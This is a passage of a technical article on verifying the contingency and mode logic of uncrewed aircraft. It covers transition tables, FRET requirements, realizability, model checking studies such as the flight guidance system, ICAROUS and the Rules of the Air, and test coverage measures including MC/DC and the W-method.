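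The drone also needs a way back from HOLD when the link recovers. A seventh event, "link restored", adds six cells to the table and doubles the combined cases to 768. The natural next state from HOLD is CRUISE. But if the link repeatedly fails for 15 seconds and recovers for one, each recovery resets the 20-second timer, so the drone never goes home and uses most of its charge hovering. The designers could prevent this by resetting the timer only after the link has been up for, say, 10 seconds.

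It is less clear what a drone already in RETURN should do when the link comes back. Jung and Nag recommend that small drones resume their operation. Large uncrewed aircraft share airspace with airliners, and *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, uses a timeline in which the incident continues after the link returns. By then controllers may have moved other traffic out of the aircraft's way, so they and the remote pilot must first agree on how it will rejoin its route.

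Timeouts differ widely. In NASA's trials, a drone was to land after 10 seconds of degraded navigation, 30 seconds without acknowledgement of its telemetry, or 300 seconds without commands. The short limit for navigation makes sense because a drone with a poor position estimate may drift out of its permitted airspace. For large aircraft, Sakakeeny and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper, presented to a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, that allows up to 30 seconds before declaring the link lost within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and up to 240 seconds elsewhere. At 180 knots, an aircraft flies 12 nautical miles in 240 seconds.

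### From structured English to logic

Most requirements still begin as English sentences. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into logical formulas. A sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. For the invented drone, an engineer might write:

Upon state = HOLD & link_down >= 20 the drone shall at the next timepoint satisfy state = RETURN

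The sentence has no scope field, so it applies to the whole flight. The words from "Upon" to "20" are the condition, "at the next timepoint" is the timing, and everything after "satisfy" is the response.

FRET's exact definitions expose ambiguities that a reader may miss. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) used FRET on a requirement for an autopilot mode that holds an aircraft's roll angle. If the angle is more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot should hold 30 degrees in the same direction. Their first version applied only when the whole condition became true, and their second applied for as long as it stayed true. FRET's simulator helped them see the difference, and they settled on a version that applies at the moment the aircraft enters the mode.

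They then checked a model of the autopilot against this final version, and the model failed. When the mode engaged at a roll angle of −90 degrees, the autopilot held 0 degrees, the angle from one step earlier. When they changed the requirement to refer to the previous angle, the model passed. However, they considered the model incomplete or faulty, so the original requirement still described what the autopilot should do, while the changed one described what the model did.

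### The Lockheed Martin autopilot

That example comes from ten problems that Lockheed Martin published to test formal analysis tools. Each combines requirements in plain English with a model in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. One of the ten is a state machine for an autopilot that can carry out a safety manoeuvre near obstacles. A separate sensor platform reports the danger. The problem has 13 requirements, and slides from NASA include these five:

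| Present state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| TRANSITION | pilot in control | STANDBY |
| TRANSITION | system supported and sensor data good | NOMINAL |
| NOMINAL | sensor data not good | MANEUVER |
| NOMINAL | pilot in control | STANDBY |
| MANEUVER | pilot in control and sensor data good | STANDBY |

In FRET's logic, the two rows for TRANSITION become

H((state = TRANSITION ∧ standby) ⇒ STATE = STANDBY)

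H((state = TRANSITION ∧ supported ∧ good) ⇒ STATE = NOMINAL)

Here H means "at every step so far", ⇒ means "implies", "state" is the current state, and "STATE" is the next state. The variable "standby" is true when the pilot is in control.

Mavridou and colleagues used model checking to compare the Simulink model with all 13 requirements, and found that seven held and six did not. The first formula above held, but the second failed when "standby", "supported" and "good" were all true. One requirement then leads to STANDBY and the other to NOMINAL, so no software can satisfy both. The model went to STANDBY, so its designers had given the pilot priority without stating this in the requirements. The second requirement held after the team added "and the pilot is not in control" to it.

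The rows for NOMINAL conflict in the same way. If the pilot is in control and the sensor data are not good, one row leads to MANEUVER and the other to STANDBY. The order of events can then determine who flies the aircraft. If the pilot takes control just before the data go bad, the autopilot goes to STANDBY. If the data go bad first, it goes to MANEUVER, and the last row lets the pilot take over only when the data are good again. Designers might have good reasons to lock the pilot out during an escape manoeuvre, but they should do so deliberately.

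### Could any software satisfy the requirements?

Requirements can be impossible to guarantee together even if they never conflict on an ordinary flight. For example, the software can satisfy both "when the link is lost, go to HOLD" and "when the battery is low, go to RETURN" on a flight where the two events never coincide. But it cannot prevent them from coinciding, and when they do, it must break one of the rules.

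A set of requirements is *realizable* if some software could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives, within any stated assumptions about its surroundings. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define this in two steps. Let *A*(*s*, *a*) mean that input *a* fits the assumptions in state *s*, and let *G*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) mean that moving to state *s*′ satisfies the requirements. A state is viable if

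Viable(*s*) = for every *a*: *A*(*s*, *a*) ⇒ there is an *s*′ with *G*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ∧ Viable(*s*′)

The requirements are realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. Viability is defined recursively, so the software must have an acceptable move now and must never reach a point where it has none.

The Lockheed Martin autopilot's 13 requirements are not realizable. Mavridou and colleagues divided them into three groups that share no outputs and found that two of the groups were impossible to satisfy. Analyzing each group separately also cut the running time of one of their algorithms from 25 minutes to less than 7 seconds.

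Pressburger and colleagues used the same analysis while writing the requirements for the concept aircraft. Their early requirements were realizable, but they allowed the aircraft to go directly from wing-borne flight at 120 knots to relying on its rotors alone. The team had specified when each mode should change but not that it should otherwise stay the same. FRET allows anything to happen in an unlisted case, whereas SCR assumes no change, so they added a "stay" requirement for each state. Using FRET's condition field for this would have kept the aircraft in its mode for just one step, because the field applies only when a condition becomes true.

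The analysis also checks whether deadlines can be met. The aircraft started at 120 knots, could change speed by at most 10 knots per step, and had to slow to 20 knots before it could enter hover mode. Slowing down takes 10 steps and changing mode takes one more, so the requirements were unrealizable with a limit of 10 steps and realizable with 11.

The tool reported that the requirements were still realizable after the team added winds of up to 30 knots. The team had expected a strong tailwind to make them impossible to meet by keeping the ground speed above 20 knots. In the tool's example, the aircraft met the speed limit by flying backwards, which the real one can do only slowly while landing. Once the team ruled out negative airspeed, the requirements were unrealizable even with 16 steps. Limiting the wind to 20 knots made them realizable in 13 steps. Realizability shows only that some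 behaviour satisfies the requirements, so engineers still have to judge whether that behaviour is sensible.

### What published requirements ask for

Published contingency requirements for small drones leave operators to fill in most of the transition table. NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, companies and universities agreed on nine requirements for the 2019 trials. Operators must be able to detect a lost link and degraded navigation, must define steps for handling each, and must collect data on what happened. They should also tell the traffic management service how they detect these problems and what their drones will do. The nine requirements do not specify the next state for either event, or which of the two has priority.

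In the 352 trial flights in Reno and Corpus Christi, operators mostly relied on their drones' built-in failsafes. A typical drone returned to its launch point after losing its link for a set time, such as five seconds, and landed if it had too few GPS satellites in view. Operators had also filed contingency plans with the traffic service to give it advance notice of what each drone would do. They reported 116 abnormal situations, some of them scripted, but only 33 led to a plan being activated. When something went wrong, the operator told a director of flight operations, who then told the service. Jung and Nag recommend automating this step by having both sides use the same thresholds to detect a problem. Otherwise, a drone can follow its own table correctly while the traffic service still has it on its original flight plan.

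Guidance for large aircraft is more specific, because controllers must predict where an aircraft will go when they cannot contact its pilot. Sakakeeny and colleagues summarise 2023 guidance from RTCA, a US standards body. An arriving aircraft that loses its link should continue as far as its last clearance allows, complete its standard arrival route if it is on one, and then fly the published approach and land.

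Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to respond "strategically and tactically" to changes in their surroundings, to their own faults, and to goals that become unavailable. A tactical response, such as an emergency landing, is immediate and fits in a cell of the table. Strategic responses change the mission, for example by dropping one delivery or reordering the others, and are harder to put in a fixed table. Designers would need a separate state for every combination of deliveries made and outstanding, and ten deliveries have 1,024 combinations.

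NASA's *Contingency Management Requirements Document* (2005), written for aircraft flying above 43,000 feet, defines a contingency as an unforeseen event that requires a response. A transition table can include only events that its designers foresaw. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of people standing where a drone is due to drop its cargo. The invented drone's table has no event for this, and it could pass the checks for completeness, determinism and realizability without anyone noticing the omission.

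## Proving properties of mode logic

The completeness and determinism tests check one transition at a time, so a transition table can pass both and still lead the aircraft into danger after five or six reasonable steps. Model checking covers whole sequences of steps by searching every state the model can reach. If a sequence breaks the stated property, the model checker returns it as a counterexample.

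### Checking the invented drone

In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz define such a model as a set of states *S*, a set of starting states *S*₀, a transition relation →, and a list of simple statements, such as "the motors are off", that are true or false in each state. Unlike the next-state function δ, the relation → can lead from one state to several others, because the model must cover every event that could come next.

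For the invented drone, each state of the model must include both the state of the software and whether the aircraft is really in the air. Without the aircraft's real position, the model could not represent a false touchdown. Six software states and two positions make 12 combinations. To keep the example small, the model has no failsafes during TAKEOFF. It starts with the software in GROUND and the drone on the ground.

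The property to check is that the motors never stop unless the aircraft is on the ground. The motors are off only in GROUND, so the property becomes

□(state = GROUND ⇒ ¬airborne)

The symbol □ comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □*p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |
| ◇*p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
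| ○*p* | *p* is true at the next step |
| *p* U *q* | *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true until then |

Suppose first that the touchdown sensor is perfect, so "touchdown detected" occurs only when the drone is on the ground. The checker starts a list with the starting combination. It then removes each combination from the list in turn, finds every combination one step away, tests the property there, and adds any new ones to the end of the list. When the list is empty, the checker has found eight combinations. The drone can be on the ground in GROUND, TAKEOFF or LAND, and in the air in every state except GROUND. The property holds in all eight combinations, so it holds for every flight the model allows, however many deliveries the drone makes.

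Now let the sensor report a touchdown at any time. The search reaches a ninth combination, and the checker returns the shortest route to it:

| Step | Event | Software state | Aircraft | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | GROUND | on the ground | off |
| 1 | launch order | TAKEOFF | on the ground | on |
| 2 | lift-off | TAKEOFF | in the air | on |
| 3 | cruising height reached | CRUISE | in the air | on |
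| 4 | destination reached | LAND | in the air | on |
| 5 | touchdown detected | GROUND | in the air | off |

Someone still has to locate the error. According to Humphrey and Muñoz, it can be in the specification, which may not express what its author meant; in the model, which may misrepresent the design; or in the design itself. An engineer who trusted the touchdown sensor might call this a modelling error and restore the assumption that the sensor is always right. That is hard to defend after the two Amazon drones cut their motors about 200 feet up, so the design has to change.

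Suppose the designers require a lidar and a switch to agree before the motors stop. If the model lets either sensor be wrong but never both at once, the property holds. If both can be wrong together, the checker returns nearly the same counterexample. An ordinary model checker ignores probability, so it treats an error that occurs on one flight in ten the same as one that occurs on one flight in a million. Some tools, such as PRISM, calculate probabilities, but they need the error rates as inputs. With the others, the proof depends on which errors the engineers allow in the model.

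### Properties that something eventually happens

The property about the motors is a *safety property*, which means that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually does. For example, the drone should always come down after losing its link:

□(link lost ⇒ ◇(state = GROUND))

A safety property fails at a definite moment, so its counterexample is a finite list of steps. A liveness property fails if a required event never happens. A finite list of steps can't show this, because the event might still come later, so the counterexample is a path that ends in a loop which can repeat for ever.

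The invented drone fails this property because its table has no event for a restored link, so after a brief dropout it can stay in HOLD for the rest of the path. The property holds if we assume that the battery must run low sooner or later and that every flight home and every descent ends. These assumptions do not improve the design. The drone can still hover until its battery is nearly empty, and the property allows this because "eventually" sets no time limit.

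A stricter requirement would be that the drone never spends more than 60 seconds in HOLD after a lost link unless a pilot has taken over. This is a safety property, and checking it requires a clock in the model. Some model checkers, such as Uppaal, are built for systems with real-time limits.

### The flight guidance studies

Much of the work on proving mode logic began with the autopilots of crewed aircraft. In the 1990s Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer, specified the mode logic of a flight guidance system. Such a system compares an aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the desired values and issues pitch and roll commands. The specification was a simplified composite of several real systems, and NASA funded a series of studies of it.

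Naydich and Nowakowski (1998), in *Flight Guidance System Validation using SPIN*, translated the specification into the input language of Spin, a widely used model checker. The specification had about 30 inputs, some with thousands of possible values, and about 60 internal variables. Even if each internal variable had only two values, there would be 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 36 years to check them all.

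They shrank the model by merging values whose differences did not affect the modes. Airspeed, for example, ran from 0 to 512, but the logic entered its overspeed mode when airspeed was more than 10 knots above a limit and left it when airspeed was at or below the limit. Three values were therefore enough: at or below the limit, up to 10 knots above it, and more than 10 knots above it.

The model was still too large for an exhaustive search, so Spin ran a partial one. It stored a short code number for each state it had visited. If two states share a number, Spin skips the second, so the search can find errors but cannot prove there are none. The search was repeated with 32 ways of calculating the numbers, because each way skips different states.

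The specification's developers had already inspected it by hand several times. The study still found two undeclared variables, a transition that could never occur, and two violations of stated properties. In one violation, the aircraft was following a radio beam to the runway when the signal changed to a type unsuitable for an approach, and the approach mode stayed active.

The other violation involved two simultaneous events. While the aircraft was climbing or descending to a selected altitude, the pilot pressed the altitude button just as the system was due to capture that altitude. Each event started its own chain of transitions, which left "altitude select" as the active vertical mode while its state machine was only "armed". The specification forbade that combination. It also limited which inputs could arrive together, but the limit did not exclude this pair because one of the events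 came from inside the system. Naydich and Nowakowski saw no obvious repair and left the problem to the designers.

### Turning mode confusion into properties

*Mode confusion* is an operator's wrong belief about which mode the system is in. In *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, Miller and Potts (1999) attribute it to the operator losing track of the mode or misunderstanding how the automation works. They cite a study that found 184 such incidents in NASA's reporting system, 74% of them involving vertical navigation. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, 73% said they had selected a wrong mode by mistake.

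Because a model of the software does not contain the pilot's beliefs, a model checker can find mode confusion only indirectly, by looking for design features that have confused pilots before. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues looked for such features by trying to prove properties that they expected to be false. One was that the mode never changes without crew input. The proof attempt failed and produced a list of exceptions. For instance, flying too fast while the guidance display was off turned the display on and selected new modes.

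Other features lead to similar properties:

| Feature that can confuse | Property to try to prove | What the failures list |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | Without a crew input, the mode stays the same | Events that change the mode unprompted |
| Ignored command | Every crew input changes something visible | Inputs that have no visible effect |
| Side effect | Each input has only its main effect | Everything else that the input changes |
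| Poor feedback | States with different modes have different displays | Modes that look alike |

*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) applied this approach to a later version of the specification. A committee of engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists had singled out a default mode called ROLL, which pilots never select directly. The researchers knew of 19 ways into it. When they tried to prove that each one worked, they found exceptions, such as a second switch pressed at the same time. They then tried to prove that there were no others, and found two more. None of the 21 was surprising afterwards, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all.

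A *hidden mode* changes how the system responds without appearing on the display. To find hidden modes, Joshi and colleagues worked out what determined each switch's effect and checked whether the pilot could see it. One switch could turn off the mode labels on the pilot's display only if the copilot's guidance was also off, and the pilot could check that only by looking at the copilot's display. The team thought this was an unlikely source of confusion. Watchkeeper's false "on ground" state was a much more dangerous hidden mode.

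The invented drone has an ignored command. If a pilot claims control while the drone is in HOLD, it stays in HOLD to await instructions, so the pilot cannot tell from the mode whether the command arrived. A separate "pilot in control" state would solve this. The analysis finds such cases, but people still have to judge which ones matter, because some indirect mode changes are the reason for having an autopilot.

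Joshi and colleagues used a model checker, NuSMV, and a theorem prover, PVS. NuSMV runs automatically and could handle this mode logic because it processes whole sets of states at once. It returns only one counterexample at a time, so the user has to rule out each one and run it again. PVS derives results by rules of logic, which takes more skill, but it shows all the unproved cases together. It could also express the last property in the table, which compares two unrelated states. Temporal logic cannot express this comparison because it describes what happens along a sequence of steps. The proof succeeded, so in that model no two sets of modes looked the same to the pilot.

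### The Rules of the Air as formulas

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to apply the rules of flight, so its software may have to. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues began with three of Britain's Rules of the Air. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must turn left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The two turning rules conflict if aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, so the team's formula for left turns applies only when nothing is approaching, which gives priority to avoiding a collision. All three formulas held in a small Spin model.

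*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, the larger study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, lists 23 properties of a program called the Executive, which directs a simulated aircraft from taxiing out to parking. Seven come from the Rules of the Air and 14 from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The other two concern separation in feet and the program's handling of fuel data. The model checker ran the Executive's actual code, so the team didn't have to write a separate model of the program, but they still had to model its surroundings.

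The formulas refer to what the Executive "believes", meaning the data it has stored. The formula for a head-on meeting is

□(B(intruder) ⇒ ◇B(emergency avoid))

where B(*x*) means that *x* is among the stored data. If the Executive has a record of an intruder, it will eventually record that it has entered its avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will choose a right turn, that the flight controls will carry it out, and that the sensors are accurate. With those assumptions, the same formula represents three different rules about collisions.

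The checker found an error in how the Executive handled fuel data. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old one at only two, so it could hold two readings at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not exposed the error because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. The checker found it in 5 minutes 41 seconds, after exploring 28 states. Checking the corrected program took nearly two hours, although it had only 365 states, because running real code is slow.

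Checking the rule that aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart requires distances, which the first model of the surroundings did not contain. The team added positions, headings and speeds for a single head-on meeting at constant height. The checker tried every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of 1 metre, and the rule held each time. At a range of 20,000 feet, the model gave a closest approach of 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet. The model had let the aircraft turn instantly, and with a realistic turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second it gave 929 feet.

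The corrected model still overestimated the closest approach by 109 feet. That error is tolerable when the simulator shows 320 feet to spare, but if the model had shown a closest approach of 550 feet, the proof would have been weak evidence about the real aircraft. The detailed model also covers fewer situations, because the checker tries only the encounters that someone has set up with positions and speeds. When the sensor is just a signal that can be on or off at any time, the checker tries both values at every step. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models, from simple to detailed.

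### A contingency policy and a NASA prototype

*Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Usach, Vila and colleagues, 2018) models a safety monitor with seven states. One is normal operation, one is flight termination (for example by parachute), and the other five each handle one problem: a lost link, poor satellite navigation, loss of control, nearby traffic, or an approaching boundary. If a second problem arises before the first is over, the monitor terminates the flight.

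They wrote the properties in *computation tree logic* (CTL), which can also describe what is possible. In CTL, AG means "in every reachable state", AX means "at every possible next step", and EF means "some path leads to". Two of their properties are

AG(hard event ⇒ AX(state = termination))

AG EF(state = termination)

A "hard event" is one that calls for immediate termination, such as crossing the outer boundary. The second formula expresses a property that LTL cannot, namely that termination always remains possible, whether or not it ever happens.

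NuSMV confirmed all the properties, and Usach and colleagues conclude that the policy is correct. It is correct in that it has the properties they stated. Some of these repeat rows of the transition table in another notation, so checking them can catch a slip in the table but not a bad decision. Under this policy, an aircraft that has lost its link and then meets traffic ends its flight, even if it could have avoided the traffic. The model also allows only one event per step, so it leaves out problems that arise together. Usach and colleagues offer the policy as a demonstration, not for use on a particular aircraft.

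Humphrey and Muñoz started from a fault that the developers of ICAROUS had already noticed. ICAROUS is a NASA prototype that combines software modules for tasks such as avoiding traffic and staying inside a geofence. Each behaviour, such as taking off or landing, has a trigger and a priority, and only the active behaviour with the highest priority runs. The behaviour that should start the flight plan after take-off never triggered, so the developers had added code to start it separately.

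The two researchers modelled three of the system's components in Spin, with a flight plan of fixed length, and went through four versions:

| Version | What Spin showed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trigger waited for the mission state "flight", which nothing ever set | Set it at the end of take-off |
| 2 | The behaviour restarted repeatedly and sent the same plan each time | Send the plan once and keep the behaviour active |
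| 3 | Landing interrupted the behaviour, which skipped its shutdown step | Run the shutdown step first |
| 4 | All eight stated properties held | |

Each repair exposed another fault. If the researchers had stopped when the trigger worked, the behaviour would have kept restarting instead of never starting.

They then put the changes into an experimental version of the real code and removed the workaround. This version passed 43 of the 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic-monitoring module, which the model did not include. The proof was sound for the three components in the model, but it did not cover the repair's effect on that module.

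### Continuous flight and bounded errors

Mode logic changes in steps, but a guard may compare a threshold with a measurement that changes continuously, such as speed or height. For example, a landing aircraft has to raise its nose just before touchdown to slow its descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. If the software starts the flare too late, the aircraft hits the runway hard.

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich developed an automatic landing system for the SAGITTA Demonstrator, an experimental uncrewed aircraft, and used it on the aircraft's first flight. They tested the decision to flare with the usual method, Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many landings with randomly chosen errors. They also used a model checker to prove that the logic always starts the flare in time for an acceptable touchdown, as long as the errors in measured height and in the aircraft's response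 stay within the bounds given by the analysis. The proof took much less computing time than the simulations.

A simpler calculation shows what such a proof provides. Suppose the invented drone descends at 2 metres per second, must touch down at no more than 0.5, and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs

(2² − 0.5²) / (2 × 0.5) = 3.75 metres

If the measured height is never wrong by more than half a metre, the drone is safe if it starts to slow at a reading of 4.25 metres. This holds for every error within the bound, including combinations that random trials might miss. If the sensor reads a metre too high, the drone is at 3.25 metres when it starts to slow, and it lands at almost 0.9 metres per second.

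Monte Carlo simulation gives an idea of how often landings go wrong, which the proof does not. If 3,000 random landings all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would fail, as long as the random errors resemble the real ones. The proof covers every case, but only within its bounds, so the two methods work best together.

*Reachability analysis* extends this idea from one decision to a stretch of flight. It calculates a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach, rather than a single path. In one test case, a small drone cruises at 250 feet and 30 knots towards redwoods 360 feet tall. It switches to climb mode 1,000 feet before the first trees, which gives it about 20 seconds to gain 110 feet. For every starting position, height and speed within set ranges, the calculated region stayed clear of the trees, even when a small disturbance affected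 the drone's vertical speed. With a larger disturbance, the region overlapped the trees. An overlap does not prove that the drone can crash, because the calculated region is larger than the true one by design. The result depends heavily on how much vertical wind the engineers allow for.

### Proving components and proving whole aircraft

Chambers and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for a whole drone, and the number of possible combinations supports their view. The small model of the invented drone had 12. A timer that counts from 0 to 20 seconds multiplies that by 21, and a battery level in whole percentages multiplies it by another 101, giving 25,452. Including the 15 modes of the PX4 autopilot raises the total to 381,780, and ten yes-or-no settings raise it to about 391 million. Many of these combinations are unreachable, but the checker has to search to identify them.

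The order of events adds to the problem. The ICAROUS model runs its components in a fixed order, as the simulation does. In the version designed for flight, they run in parallel, and two components that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. Some of these orderings occasionally make the integration tests fail. Even with the fixed order, Spin could not finish checking that the aircraft reached all its waypoints in the right order. A search that stops early without finding a counterexample doesn't show whether the property holds, so Humphrey and Muñoz settled for a property about the last two waypoints.

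Engineers can also prove components separately and combine the results, an approach called *compositional verification*. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. For the hypothetical drone, the touchdown detector might guarantee that it never reports a landing above half a metre. The mode logic can then assume this and guarantee that the motors never stop above half a metre. If the detector has 10,000 states, checking it together with the 12-state model could involve 120,000 combinations, but checking the two separately involves 10,012 states.

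Checking contracts works well when they are short and the components interact in few ways. Decision logic is a good candidate because it consists of discrete choices. Dinh and Holvoet applied five model checkers to the decisions of a drone that inspects pylons. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, by Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, describes Airbus's experiments with model checking on a safety-critical system. The failed ICAROUS test shows the danger of overlooking an interaction, since only contracts that have been written down can be checked.

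The other reply, which the SAGITTA engineers used, is to accept uncertainty but bound it. A proof then needs only limits that the real errors never exceed, not a perfect model of the air or the sensors. Both replies make proof practical for parts of an aircraft, so neither contradicts Chambers and colleagues.

Each approach relies on assumptions that no proof about the software can settle. If engineers had modelled Watchkeeper's altimeters as accurate, they could have proved that its touchdown window never opened above 300 feet, and the aircraft would still have crashed in the fog. Butler and colleagues also warn that nobody can guarantee that a list of properties is complete, or that each one is stated correctly. They had identified more than 50 properties for the flight guidance system, and while proving some of them, they kept finding others that the original specification had not mentioned.

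## Measuring how much of the logic has been tested

Most proofs of mode logic apply to a model of the logic, so engineers also test the code that will fly. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of items, such as states or transitions, that the tests have exercised. A figure of 100% therefore means little unless the reader knows which items were counted.

### States, transitions and pairs

Assume that the invented drone responds to every event in every state, even if the response is to change nothing. Three measures then apply to its transition table, from weakest to strongest:

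| Measure | What the tests must do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Enter every state | 6 |
| Transition coverage | Apply every event in every state | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| Transition-pair coverage | Follow every transition with every event | 36 × 6 = 216 |

State coverage is easy to reach. If the link fails in CRUISE and stays down, the drone goes through HOLD, RETURN and LAND and ends in GROUND, so one flight visits all six states. That flight exercises at most six of the 36 transitions: "link lost" in five states and "touchdown detected" in LAND.

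Testing pairs of events in sequence matters because software can store information that its state names do not show. Suppose a programmer adds a variable to HOLD that records a pilot takeover, and the software ignores "battery low" while that variable is set. Testing each event separately in HOLD finds no fault, because the drone responds correctly to "battery low" when no pilot has taken over, and it correctly stays in HOLD after "pilot takeover". Only a test that applies the takeover and then the low battery reveals that the drone hovers until its battery runs out and it falls.

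Longer sequences can also contain errors, but they have no maximum length, so they cannot all be tested. *Generating Tests from UML Specifications*, by Offutt and Abdurazik, therefore adds a level in which an engineer uses judgement to choose whole sequences that make practical sense, such as a complete delivery.

All these measures count what the tests exercised. A test also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether the run passed. If nobody checks which mode the drone entered after an event, a test can raise the coverage figure without being able to detect a wrong transition.

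### Requirements, model and code

One test can count towards the totals for requirements covered, model cells exercised and lines of code run. For example, a single test can cover the requirement that a drone in HOLD shall return to base once its link has been down for 20 seconds. In the model, that test exercises the "link lost" cell for HOLD but none of the other cells in that row. In the code, it runs the lines that produce the response but may not run neighbouring lines.

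*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation engineers combine requirements coverage and code coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has tests, and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran may point to a missing test, a requirement nobody wrote down, or a function that should not be there.

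If a tester closes such a gap by reading the code and writing a test to match, the expected result comes from the code, so the test will pass even if a programmer has reversed a guard. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, because there is no code for it.

Testing that an implementation meets one requirement is also a weaker check than testing that it matches the whole model. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example with a three-state model and a faulty implementation. Four tests are enough to establish that an implementation with no more than three states meets one chosen requirement, and the faulty implementation passes all four. A fifth test, which repeats the same input three times, produces a 1 where the model gives a 0, so the implementation differs from the model even though it meets the requirement.

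Settings also add items to test. In *Model-based Avionic Systems Testing for the Airbus Family*, Peleska describes a program that generates tests from models of aircraft functions, using the control of fasten-seat-belt signs as an example. The simplified model has three interacting state machines and two settings, one with three values and one with two. One test scenario can run under four of the six combinations, which the program finds by working out which settings affect the result. If the invented drone had ten yes-or-no settings, it could have up to 1,024 different transition tables, and testing all 36 transitions in one table would leave the others untested.

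### MC/DC on a landing guard

Transition coverage treats a guard as simply true or false, but a guard may join several conditions. Suppose the invented drone infers touchdown, and stops its motors, when all three of these are true:

- A: the software is in LAND
- B: the lidar reads less than 0.3 metres
- C: the lidar reports no fault

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is a demanding measure that regulators require for the most critical aircraft software. A decision is a whole logical expression, such as "A and B and C", and a condition is a single true-or-false test within it, such as B. According to the summary of the current aviation standard, DO-178C, in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), tests must make every condition both true and false and show that each one independently affects the decision's outcome.

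Four tests do this for the landing guard:

| Test | A: in LAND | B: low reading | C: no fault | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | stop |
| 2 | false | true | true | run |
| 3 | true | false | true | run |
| 4 | true | true | false | run |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so the change in outcome must come from A. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for B and C. The other four of the 2³ = 8 combinations each have at least two false conditions, so the motors should keep running.

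Weaker measures of code coverage require fewer tests, but those tests miss simpler mistakes. In the next table, T and F stand for true and false, and the values are given in the order A, B, C.

| Measure | Tests that satisfy it | A mistake they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: every line runs | TTT | No guard at all |
| Decision coverage: the outcome is both true and false | TTT, FTT | B and C left out |
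| Condition/decision coverage: so is every condition | TTT, FFF | "or" written for "and" |
| MC/DC | TTT, FTT, TFT, TTF | 3 metres written for 0.3 |
| Multiple condition coverage: every combination occurs | All eight | 3 metres written for 0.3 |

For *n* independent conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for about 20,000 logical expressions in critical software from five airborne systems. Four in five had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, and running all of the roughly 69 billion combinations at 100 a second would take nearly 22 years.

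The last two rows of the table show a mistake that even testing all eight combinations can miss. If the tests use a reading of 0.1 metres to make B true and 50 metres to make it false, they pass whether the programmer wrote 0.3 metres or 3 metres. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below, at, and just above a threshold, which here means 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 metres. MC/DC can be satisfied without these readings, but good tests of the requirement would include them.

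The figure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. Suppose another aircraft stops its motors when it is in LAND and either a switch has closed or the lidar reads low. If the programmer writes this as one expression, full MC/DC needs four tests. If the programmer stores the result of "switch or lidar" and combines it with LAND on the next line, three tests can give full MC/DC for both lines. Those three tests may not include a case where a low lidar reading alone stops the motors.

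### The W-method

None of these measures establishes that the software agrees with its model on every sequence of events. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a way to choose tests that do establish this, under stated assumptions. Chow, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, was checking designs against informal specifications, but engineers now use the method to check software against a model. Vasilevskii had found it independently, and it became known as the W-method.

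Each test brings the software to a chosen state by a fixed route, applies an event, and then applies a further sequence of events to find out which state the software is actually in.

The last part catches an error that transition coverage can miss. Suppose that when the battery runs low in CRUISE, the software sends the right warning but goes to HOLD instead of RETURN. Tests that check only outputs, such as warnings, will miss this error. But if the link then stays down for 20 seconds, a drone in HOLD records the loss and a drone in RETURN does not, so adding this event to the test shows which state the drone is in. W is a set of such event sequences, chosen so that any two states respond differently to at least one.

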